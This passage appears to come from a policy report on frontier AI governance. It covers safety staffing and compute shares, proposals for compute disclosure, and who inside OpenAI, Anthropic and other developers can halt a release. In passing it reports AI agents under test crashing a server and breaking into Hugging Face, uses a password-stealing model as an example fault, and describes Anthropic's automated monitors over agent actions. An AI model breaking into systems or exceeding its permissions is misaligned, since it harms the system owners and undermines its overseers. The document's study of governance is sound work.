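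Khan also points out that OpenAI's proposal never defines "severe risk", though several duties depend on the term. A similar problem arose in cybersecurity, where the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed a law requiring companies to report serious cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Khan adds that there is no agreed way to measure a model's progress towards self-improvement, which OpenAI considers potentially the most important safety problem of the coming decade. Without such a measure, a limit on self-improvement would be very hard to enforce.

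Khan considers the proposal's focus on catastrophe defensible but also convenient for OpenAI. The proposal leaves out fraud, privacy and discrimination, which create continuing costs for companies that sell AI products. A developer can sincerely want a law and still try to shape it in its own favour, so a legislator would do better to examine each clause than to guess at the developer's motives.

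### Expertise, large firms and foreign rivals

Opponents of compulsory rules rightly point out that an agency that doesn't understand frontier models may require useless tests or overlook the real danger. Such an agency also has to compete with developers for staff. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

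A disclosure law takes less expertise to enforce than a law that prescribes tests. A state lawyer doesn't need to know how to design a better test to prove that a company skipped one it had promised. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. But a government needs its own specialists to judge whether the promised test was any good. OpenAI suggests letting the federal center hire quickly and pay competitive salaries, and Khan notes that with only about five frontier developers, a government team could do the assessments itself. Congress could fund such a team, though it would take time to build.

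Another objection is that regulation favours large companies. Suppose complying with a law costs any developer $10 million a year. That is 0.025% of revenue for a company that earns $40 billion, but 2% for one that earns $500 million. Large developers might welcome the expense if it kept smaller competitors out of the market.

California's revenue threshold addresses much of this objection, since developers that earn less than $500 million have far lighter duties. A growing company's costs would still rise suddenly when it crossed the threshold. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan to a "tollbooth" for start-ups entering the frontier, and notes that the plan doesn't specify where the threshold would be or who would pay. Legislators could phase in the duties or subsidise a company's first audit. Exempting small developers completely would be riskier, because a company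 with little revenue could still train a dangerous model if investors gave it enough money.

Foreign competition is harder to deal with. In the two-company example, suppose a third developer abroad ignores the law and takes business from the other two while they run their checks. Each domestic company earns $900 million if both check and $700 million if neither does, so they are still better off under the law unless the foreign developer takes more than $200 million from each. A check that delays a launch by a few weeks might cost each company less than that, but a year's halt to training would probably cost more.

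A government can also apply its rules to everyone who sells in its market, as the EU does. OpenAI proposes that federal agencies refuse to use frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation, which would also affect foreign developers. These measures give a foreign company a reason to comply if it wants American or European customers. They do much less about a model whose weights anyone can download, and nothing about a model that a foreign company or government trains for its own use. Restraining those developers would take an agreement with the countries where they work.

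## How much staff and computing power companies give to safety

The arguments for and against hiring more safety staff depend on how many there are now and what resources they have. Developers publish little about either. The best evidence comes from a columnist's count of staff, one company's account of its computing power for a single week, and studies that infer priorities from job postings and published research.

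### Counting the staff

The best-known count comes from Bloomberg technology columnist Parmy Olson. In a March 2026 column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, she made a "rough estimate" of how AI companies divide their staff and concluded that everyone working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight (Olson, 2026). According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI had about 200 of the 373 and xAI had two or three, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

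The true number of safety staff would have to be three times the count to reach a tenth of the workforce. But Mentat points out that the count doesn't define safety work, and changing the definition can easily triple the result.

A September 2025 estimate of the size of the AI safety field gives very different numbers for the same companies. Its compiler listed organisations known for safety work, visited their websites and estimated how many full-time workers each had. The total was about 1,100 people, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in fields such as policy and advocacy. AI developers employed about a tenth of them.

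| Developer | Technical safety staff, 2025 estimate | Governance staff, 2025 estimate | Safety staff, Olson's 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 | About 200 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 | About 170 with Anthropic |
| Anthropic | 40 | Not listed | About 170 with Google DeepMind |
| xAI | Not listed | Not listed | 2 or 3 |
| Meta | 5 | Not listed | Not counted |

Two estimates of safety staffing, made six months apart, put OpenAI's safety staff at 25 and then 200. The staff is unlikely to have grown that much in six months. The 2025 list, which gave the lower figure, focused on research into very capable AI and its governance, so it probably left out most of the people who run safeguards or investigate misuse. Neither estimate covers any Chinese developers.

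The total workforce in these calculations also changes quickly. Anthropic had roughly 2,000 employees in February 2026 (Olson, 2026, *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*), around 3,000 in May (Palazzolo, *Anthropic*, an organisation chart for The Information) and more than 5,000 by November. If 100 employees had worked on safety throughout (an invented figure), their share would have fallen from about 5% to about 2%.

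OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce to 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026). Its 200 safety staff would have been just under 5% of employees before the expansion and would be 2.5% after it. The company would have to hire nearly 200 more safety staff to keep the share constant.

A fall in the share of staff who work on safety isn't always a bad sign. Hiring 1,000 salespeople would lower the share without immediately making a developer's models more dangerous, although more customers will eventually mean more misuse to investigate. Olson's total includes salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, so the number of safety staff for every hundred people who build models would be a better guide to whether safety work is keeping up.

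### Who counts as safety staff

Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees, including the people in the table below. All the figures are invented. Each row adds one more group to the count.

| Group added to the count | People | Running total | Share of all employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 40 | 40 | 0.8% |
| Alignment and interpretability research | 80 | 120 | 2.4% |
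| Safeguards against misuse | 60 | 180 | 3.6% |
| Content moderation | 150 | 330 | 6.6% |
| Information security | 200 | 530 | 10.6% |
| Privacy | 50 | 580 | 11.6% |

Depending on which jobs count as safety work, the same staff list could support the company's claim that more than one employee in nine works on safety or a critic's claim that fewer than one in a hundred does.

People can reasonably disagree about every row after the first. Critics who think alignment research mostly makes models easier to sell would remove those 80 people, which would cut the share in the third row from 3.6% to 2%. People worried about fraud and abuse today would want to include content moderators. But the number of moderators a company needs depends heavily on how many people use its products, so a popular chatbot with weak protections could have more of them than a dangerous research model.

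Security staff are the hardest group to classify. Protecting a model's weights is safety work because it stops thieves from running the model without its safeguards. But security staff who protect payroll records do the same job as their counterparts at a bank. If 50 of the 200 security staff guard the weights and related systems, counting only those 50 would put the company's safety share at 7.6% before adding privacy staff. Much privacy work is ordinary legal compliance, though some of it prevents a model from revealing personal data.

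A workable rule is to count as safety staff only people whose main job concerns harm from the company's models. This includes security staff who protect model weights but not those who protect payroll. The rule doesn't settle how to count alignment researchers whose work makes a model both safer and more useful, so a company that follows it still has to explain how it classified them.

A count of full-time safety staff also misses people who do safety work alongside another job. If 200 engineers each spend a tenth of their time on safeguards, they do the work of 20 full-time employees, but Olson's measure would count none of them.

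Reorganisations can change the count too. OpenAI dissolved its Mission Alignment group in February 2026 and spread its six members across research and product teams (苗, 2026, *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？*). A count based on team names would have fallen by six even if all six had kept doing the same work. OpenAI later placed its safety teams under a vice president for research and safety. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said this would involve safety staff earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches. It may do so, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell the safety teams from the model-building teams.

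### One week at Anthropic

The most informative figure for computing power comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. The company estimated that from 13 to 20 July, safety research used about 6% of its research computing power, which is the capacity it uses to develop models rather than serve customers.

Anthropic called the 6% a conservative estimate because it used a narrow definition of safety. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), it left out work that improved both safety and capability, as well as the computing power that runs its safety classifiers, the separate programs that check for dangerous requests.

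The first exclusion could greatly affect the reported share. Anthropic put 6% of its research computing power into work it counted as safety. If a tenth of the remaining 94% went to work with both purposes (an invented proportion), counting that work as safety would raise the share to 15.4%.

Leaving ambiguous work out of the safety count makes it harder for companies to relabel capabilities work as safety. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) recommend similar caution in a definition that governments or companies could use to limit the computing power spent on making models more capable. They accept that the boundary is too fuzzy to define perfectly, and would rather count a harmless project as capabilities work than let a company disguise capabilities work as something else. A definition built this way will tend to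 understate safety work, which is the safer error when companies have a reason to exaggerate it.

The 6% is far below the third of research budgets that Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors proposed, and below the 20% of computing power that OpenAI promised one safety effort in 2023. However, neither target used Anthropic's narrow definition, and the one-third target also covered spending on staff.

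Safety research also tends to need less computing power than training a frontier model. A researcher who reads records of a model's behaviour to find out why it stole a password may use very little. For this reason, Anthropic warned that the percentage doesn't measure its whole effort on safety. A low share would be more worrying if safety researchers were waiting for chips, so it would also be useful to know how many experiments they had to postpone.

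A single week is also a small sample. If safety research used 6 of 100 units of computing power and a new training run then added 40 units, the safety share would drop to 4.3%, even though safety researchers still had the same 6 units. A company could make its safety share look larger by choosing a week between large training runs. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, but figures covering a year would remove the doubt.

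News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. 凤凰网 says safety work took 12% of the computing power used in Anthropic's AI-driven research, which would be twice safety's share of the company's research overall. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* says AI-driven research took 12% of all research computing power, in which case the figure wouldn't measure safety work at all. It shouldn't be used as evidence about safety spending until someone resolves the conflict.

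Percentages also don't show how much computing power is involved. Six per cent of a very large developer's research capacity could exceed half of a small one's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a method for estimating, from outside, how much computing power OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI's parent company each use for research and for serving customers. Multiplying a reliable safety percentage by such an estimate would give an absolute amount. This is currently possible only for Anthropic, for one week in July.

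### Job postings and publications

Companies' public job postings give outsiders a view of where they plan to grow. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted the open roles at leading developers in early March 2026 for the research group Epoch AI.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Research roles, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |
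| Sales and related roles, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Sales and related roles a year earlier | 17% | 18% |

Anthropic was advertising about two and a half times as many sales roles as research roles, and OpenAI four times as many. Much of the growth was in technical jobs that help customers use the models. OpenAI's postings also included 21 roles for designing its own chips, about 3% of the total, which implies roughly 700 openings, about 50 of them in research.

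These figures show that both companies were expanding commercially, but they are weak evidence about safety hiring because Denain and Hutcheson don't report a safety category. A company might list an alignment researcher under research, someone who investigates misuse under operations, and someone who protects the model weights under engineering. Research roles made up 12% of Anthropic's openings and 7% of OpenAI's, so safety researchers can't have made up more than that unless the companies listed some of them elsewhere.

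Postings also describe only vacancies, and a stable team of 100 may have none. Denain and Hutcheson add that one posting might lead to ten hires or none. Shares of postings can mislead too, because they depend on hiring elsewhere in the company. If a company with 60 research vacancies among 500 adds 200 sales vacancies, it still has 60 research vacancies, but their share falls from 12% to under 9%.

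Published research might be a more direct measure, because it shows completed work. In January 2026, Finke's *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. Finke used Google's Gemini model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, then sorted the items into safety and everything else, and fitted a trend for each company.

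The safety share of Anthropic's posts fell steadily, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company rested mainly on its output around 2023, and that someone judging by recent output alone might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally.

That conclusion is too strong for the data. One reader noticed that Finke had missed many posts because Anthropic puts much of its safety research on a separate alignment site. Another pointed out that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its Gemini models, which lowers its safety share but has no bearing on how it develops Gemini. The uncertainty ranges for the three companies also overlapped or nearly did. Finke acknowledged that counting a blog post and a research paper equally was a serious weakness.

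A more basic problem with counting publications is that it can overstate safety's share of a company's research. Developers have commercial reasons to keep their best methods for improving models secret, and much less reason to hide safety research. Suppose a company finishes 100 safety projects and 900 others in a year, and publishes 30 of the safety projects and 18 of the others. Safety would make up about 63% of its publications but only 10% of its work. The company could raise the published share further by publishing less of its other research. Adding the missing posts to the collection of papers would not correct this bias.

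### What the numbers leave out

One developer might have 300 safety staff, give them 1% of its research computing power and show them each model a week before launch. Another might have 60 safety staff, give them 10% and involve them from the start of training. The second would probably find the password-stealing fault earlier, while it still had time to retrain the model, even though the first would look five times as committed by headcount. Neither headcount nor computing power shows whether either team could delay the launch.

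The pace of releases also affects how much safety work each model gets. According to 苗, Mark Chen said that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at much shorter intervals, which had made coordination on safety a bigger problem than ever. If 200 safety staff spend a year on four releases, each release gets 50 person-years of work. With twelve releases, each gets fewer than 17. Unless its tests had become faster, the company would have to triple its safety staff to give every release the same attention.

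A headcount also gives a new graduate the same weight as a researcher with ten years of experience, which is a serious flaw if Rohin Shah is right that much depends on having the right people. It would help if companies also published their safety staff's experience and turnover, though neither measures skill directly.

Headcounts will also become a less useful measure of safety effort as AI does more of the work. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The company relies on automated systems to supervise its AI agents. One system checks actions before an agent takes them, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions. Another reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. About 50 of those transcripts reach a person.

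A few employees could read 50 transcripts a week, so a headcount would barely reflect all this monitoring. A small team might therefore supervise far more activity than its size suggests, but it might also be too small if some of the other 99,950 transcripts needed human review. Anthropic could check by having people read a random sample of those transcripts, and could publish how often they found a problem the system had missed.

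### Disclosures that would allow a comparison

Anthropic described computing power as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Chips leave records of what they ran and for how long, whereas a manager can quickly change an employee's job title. But comparing developers would require common definitions and independent checks, and Anthropic acknowledged that neither exists yet. It plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, so that they can monitor such figures.

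Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that every frontier developer regularly report how it divides its computing power among AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, wants companies to slow down, and these reports would let them prove that they had. The reports would also reveal much about what companies spend on safety.

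*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could account for its use of computing power. The company would log every job that runs on its chips, including who started it and what code and data it used. It would measure the use of different chips in a common unit and sort the jobs into categories, such as serving customers, running safeguards, research that makes models more capable, and research that doesn't. It would also estimate how much capacity sat idle. An auditor would then verify the totals.

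The separate categories would show which total a percentage refers to. In Dean and Larsen's invented example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research, 4% on other research and 4% on safeguard classifiers. The other research is 4% of all computing power but about 6% of research computing power. Adding the classifiers to both the safety work and the research total raises that 6% to about 11%. A company could truthfully quote any of these numbers, so readers need the whole breakdown.

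Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish a report every two weeks, with an estimate of its errors and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that the company says don't improve capabilities. These projects would be chosen at random, with those that use more computing power more likely to be picked, so mislabeling a large project would be risky. Frequent reports would also stop a company from choosing a convenient week to report on.

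A determined company could still cheat, for example by running research on computers it hadn't declared. Dean and Larsen think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6% even then. That would be accurate enough to check whether a company had cut capabilities research from two-thirds of its computing power to a fifth. But if they mean percentage points, the error could be as large as the entire share Anthropic reported for safety. To compare safety spending, auditors would need to examine the safety projects more closely.

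Dean and Larsen would first put the reports in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial disclosures or another channel with stronger penalties for false statements. Investors can sue over a material falsehood in a document such as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public. Companies that haven't listed their shares would need a different requirement.

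Staff figures would need similar treatment. Each developer could report full-time equivalents on the same date, with separate lines for capability testing, alignment research, safeguards, content moderation, security and privacy. Readers could then apply their own definition of safety. Each developer should also report how many people build models, and count the staff who run safety controls separately from those who check them. The number who check controls is especially useful because the White House Accord's published commitments set no minimum size for the internal team due by 31 December, so a team as small as the one Olson counted at xAI could meet the requirement.

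## Who inside a company can stop a model

A safety team that finds a serious fault a week before a launch needs someone with the authority to delay the launch. At frontier developers, that person is usually the chief executive or another senior manager, who must also consider revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic have each also given some power to a body outside management. OpenAI's can forbid a particular launch, while Anthropic's mainly chooses directors, who could then forbid one.

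### OpenAI

If OpenAI's testers found the password-stealing fault in a new model, the finding would go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that judges how dangerous a model's capabilities are and whether its safeguards are good enough. The group can recommend a delay but can't order one. The final decision belongs to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

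The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can overrule him. It owns only 26% of the business, but it holds special shares that give it control. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, in return for a list of conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains four that bear on releases:

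- The nonprofit's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee gets a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- In deciding safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' profits.

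The committee's power to halt a release is unusually broad, because it could stop the password-stealing model even if the company's safety framework didn't mention password theft. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee.

Under the rule about the mission, if Altman warned that a month's delay would cost $500 million (an invented figure), the directors would have to ignore the money. They could, however, consider a warning that the delay would let a less careful rival take the lead, because that affects humanity as well as OpenAI.

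How independently these powers are used depends on who holds them. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, found that every member of the nonprofit's board but one also sat on the company's board. They included Altman and Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. Two directors who had recently joined both, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The only nonprofit director not on the company's board was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. The memorandum bars him from joining the company's board but lets him attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive.

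Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board later that month and became a non-voting observer on the company's. The terms in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, not sit on the company's board. Christiano's appointment meets that requirement. California's version calls for one "current" nonprofit director besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano wasn't a director when OpenAI signed it, so a strict reader could argue that another director should have given up a seat on the company's board.

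The nonprofit's power to remove the company's directors is weak because the two boards overlap so much that most of those voting would be removing themselves. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's power to halt a release is more practical because its members can use it without giving up their own seats.

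The committee also needs to know when to use that power. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Taylor described the nonprofit in court as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

Power over releases can also come too late. OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop its models before they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's tests, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed the tests three days later. Employees made these decisions while the models were still in development, and nobody has disclosed whether the committee heard about the earlier incidents.

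The committee's right of approval might cover such decisions, since the memorandum refers to safety practices in "development and deployment". But OpenAI hasn't published the contract that grants the right or explained what counts as a safety decision.

Under the agreement, OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority, and must give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to losing its sole right to appoint the company's directors. A San Francisco court would settle disputes. Neither side can end the agreement alone, but both could agree to weaken it. In June 2026, an expert told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement should its structure get in the way of a successful share offering.

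### Anthropic

At Anthropic, one manager is formally responsible for the safety policy. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to having a Responsible Scaling Officer and letting staff report breaches to that officer anonymously. Under that version, the officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough for the company to go ahead with it.

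In 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer. Kaplan would understand a warning about a model better than almost any outside director, but he was also judging research he helped to lead. The three lines of defence model would group him with the people who build the models. A junior tester who distrusted the research leadership might hesitate to send him a complaint, even anonymously.

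Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. The version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies heavily on risk reports, which explain how dangerous the company thinks its models are and why it is continuing anyway. One possible reason is that competitors' models already pose much the same danger, so another model would add little. When Anthropic relies partly on that argument, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The extra check is sensible because every company in a race can make the same argument about its competitors.

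The Trust's main power is to appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors. Anthropic designed it for five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and elect their own successors. To stop a model over the executives' objections, the Trust would normally have to persuade the directors it appoints or replace them. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter's account of the prospectus, notes that the Trust has no authority over strategy or daily management.

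The Trust can now learn more about the models. Since April 2026, it has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. It also contributes a closing commentary to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), where the trustees can object publicly if they are willing to.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post based on the company's certificate of incorporation, describes the board as it was in October 2026, a few weeks before the company sold shares to the public.

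| Who elected them | Directors |
|---|---|
| The Trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacant seat |
| Common shareholders | Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei |
| Preferred shareholders | Yasmin Razavi |

The vacancy, which the Trust had left unfilled since May, could change the outcome of a board vote. With all seats filled, the Trust's appointees could outvote the other directors four to three. The vacancy meant that the same disagreement would end in a tie, which the certificate let the chief executive break unless he had a conflict of interest. Amodei could therefore have won a vote on whether to launch a model even if every director the Trust had appointed opposed him.

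The share offering in November changed who elects the other three directors. According to Anthropic's prospectus, a company owned by the seven co-founders gets a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including those elections. Selling more shares to the public doesn't dilute that majority.

This protects the founders from investors who want a risky model released. It also means investors can't replace the founders for releasing one. If most of the remaining founders can't agree on how to vote, the special share generally follows the vote of the ordinary shareholders, so a split among the founders could leave the decision to investors.

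It is less clear who can overrule the Trust itself. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the Trust's designers described a way for a large enough majority of shareholders to change the arrangement. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust. loops found no such mechanism in the certificate and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which wasn't public.

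Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees support them. Employees get a separate class of shares that carry votes only on certain matters. On this reading, a Trust that tried to block a popular launch would need some support among the staff, many of whom would profit from the launch. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks competent at corporate governance but not at AI safety.

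The prospectus explains in detail who elects whom, but it doesn't make clear who makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board. As in other corporations, the directors could order the chief executive to stop a release. But they would have to learn about the problem and vote on it, whereas OpenAI's committee has a written right to intervene.

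The two companies also differ in what directors may consider. Anthropic's directors must balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of people the company affects, and its public purpose of developing AI responsibly. They could legitimately treat the $500 million that OpenAI's directors would have to ignore as a reason to launch. This matters more now that Anthropic's shares trade every day and a delay can move the price.

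### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

The other developers leave more of the decision to management. The table gives the arrangements in their 2025 safety frameworks, which they may have revised since.

| Developer | Who approves a release | Who controls the shareholders' votes |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | An internal governance council, for a model that has reached a dangerous capability level | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half of Alphabet's votes |
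| Meta | A leadership team, after reviewers have examined the remaining risk | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% |
| xAI | Not specified | Elon Musk, through SpaceX |
| Microsoft | The executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | No single shareholder |

Google DeepMind's framework is the most explicit about process. Developers prepare a "safety case", a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a council must find it adequate before the model becomes generally available. The February 2025 version named three internal councils as examples of bodies that might do this. It did not specify whether Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, or Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, could overrule them.

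Meta's leadership team can ask for more tests, demand further safeguards or approve the launch. Microsoft's executives receive the test results and a recommendation. The company promised to pause if it found a risk it couldn't reduce enough. Either process could stop the password-stealing model, but only if senior managers agreed.

xAI's August 2025 framework planned to make particular employees responsible for particular risks, and included shutting a system down temporarily among its possible responses to an emergency. That could help after the model had started breaking into systems. The framework didn't assign anyone the decision to keep it from launching.

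All four companies have a board of directors above management, but at Meta and SpaceX the chief executive controls the votes that elect the board. A director who tried to block a launch that Zuckerberg or Musk wanted could lose their seat at the next election. The Accord's board committees would have the same problem at these two companies, even if their members were independent when they joined.

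### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The main test so far of a board's legal power over a frontier developer took place at OpenAI, two years before the memorandum. On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board clearly had the authority to dismiss him. OpenAI had no dominant shareholder who could stop it, and investors had accepted the nonprofit's control when they invested.

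Altman returned within four days. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed for his reinstatement. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI's board was trying to stop a particular model when it dismissed Altman, and the evidence is weak for the common account that a safety board lost to commercial interests. The law firm WilmerHale later investigated. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that the directors dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of development. OpenAI didn't publish the full report, and Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute what happened.

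The 2023 crisis is a poor guide to how staff would react to a halted launch. Employees then faced losing a popular chief executive and possibly a profitable share sale. A six-week delay would harm them much less, and some might have asked for it. The old board also gave staff only a vague explanation, whereas a committee that stopped a model could show them the test results.

If OpenAI's chief executive ignored the safety committee, the nonprofit could sue the company over their contract. The 2023 board had no equivalent option, but the model might launch before the case was decided. The nonprofit's quickest remedy would be to dismiss the chief executive. The board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board, which might make a future board hesitate to do the same.

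The four directors appointed by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could in principle vote to replace Dario Amodei as chief executive, but the founders' votes could keep him on the board. Many employees would also be loyal to him and could leave to join a competitor.

### Models that companies have held back

The best evidence that anyone outside management has delayed a model is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the nonprofit's mission. Kolter testified that the Safety and Security Committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more information before a final review had caused delays on many other occasions. He said that the company hadn't pushed back.

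Kolter's testimony is stronger evidence than a company's press release because he was under oath and was describing formal requests by a body that management doesn't control. It also suggests that the committee routinely reviews models before launch, so it doesn't have to wait for somebody to raise an alarm. If the testimony is accurate, critics are wrong to treat the committee as purely symbolic.

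Kolter's account, as Not For Private Gain quotes it, doesn't identify the models, the faults or the length of the delays. It would be true whether the committee asked for three more days to read a report or held back a dangerous model for three months. OpenAI also had an interest in showing that the nonprofit had real power, since that was part of what Musk disputed. Because the company agreed each time, nobody has seen what would happen if Altman refused.

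The evidence for the other known delays comes from the companies themselves. When OpenAI's Astra model approached the "Critical" level for hacking in the summer of 2026, the company paused some of its training and testing. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. By then OpenAI was under heavy pressure over the Hugging Face incident, so the pause may be better evidence of how the company behaves after a public failure than of how it normally behaves. It is also unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group, Altman or the committee made the decision.

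Anthropic's four-month delay of Mythos belongs in the same group, and so does a newer decision. On 30 November 2026, Amodei published an essay announcing that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it.

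News reports disagreed about what Anthropic had stopped. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) described a delay in training. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in releases. The difference matters because a company that postpones pretraining can still release models it has already trained, and Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5.2 only three weeks earlier. The passage StanislavKrym quotes concerns pretraining.

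Delaying that stage may be the more useful precaution. A model that doesn't exist yet can't escape during a test or be stolen, and the security team gets time to prepare. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also made the decision without waiting for its rivals, although a month earlier Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as ruling out a unilateral slowdown.

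Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay. That makes the delay harder to use as proof of sacrifice, though the precaution is no less real. A bigger problem is that only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have started training. Companies postpone training for many reasons, including late chips and unfinished data. Records of what ran on Anthropic's computers could confirm that no large run began before January, but they couldn't show the reason.

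Amodei wrote that "we" had made the decision, which could mean the executives, the board or the whole company. Nothing in his account suggests that anyone had to overrule him. None of the known delays at either company involved a chief executive who is on record as wanting to go ahead. Proving that someone inside a company refused would require a record of what management proposed, who objected and what happened next, preferably from someone other than the person who claims credit for the delay.

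OpenAI could provide much of this without exposing commercial secrets. The memorandum requires the company to publish a report on its mission at least once a year, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to disclose when and how the committee has delayed or halted models. Even a list without the models' names would show whether the two formal requests lasted days or months. Anthropic could do the same for its board and the Trust. The Trust's commentary in the company's annual report would be a natural place to record any launch the trustees had opposed.

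## What happened when safety staff raised objections

Safety staff who can't stop a model themselves have to persuade someone with the authority to do so. Most of the documented attempts happened at OpenAI, and they ended differently. On 28 September 2026 the company cancelled a model because of faults its researchers had found. Three days later it confirmed that it had parted ways with three safety researchers.

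### The end of Superalignment

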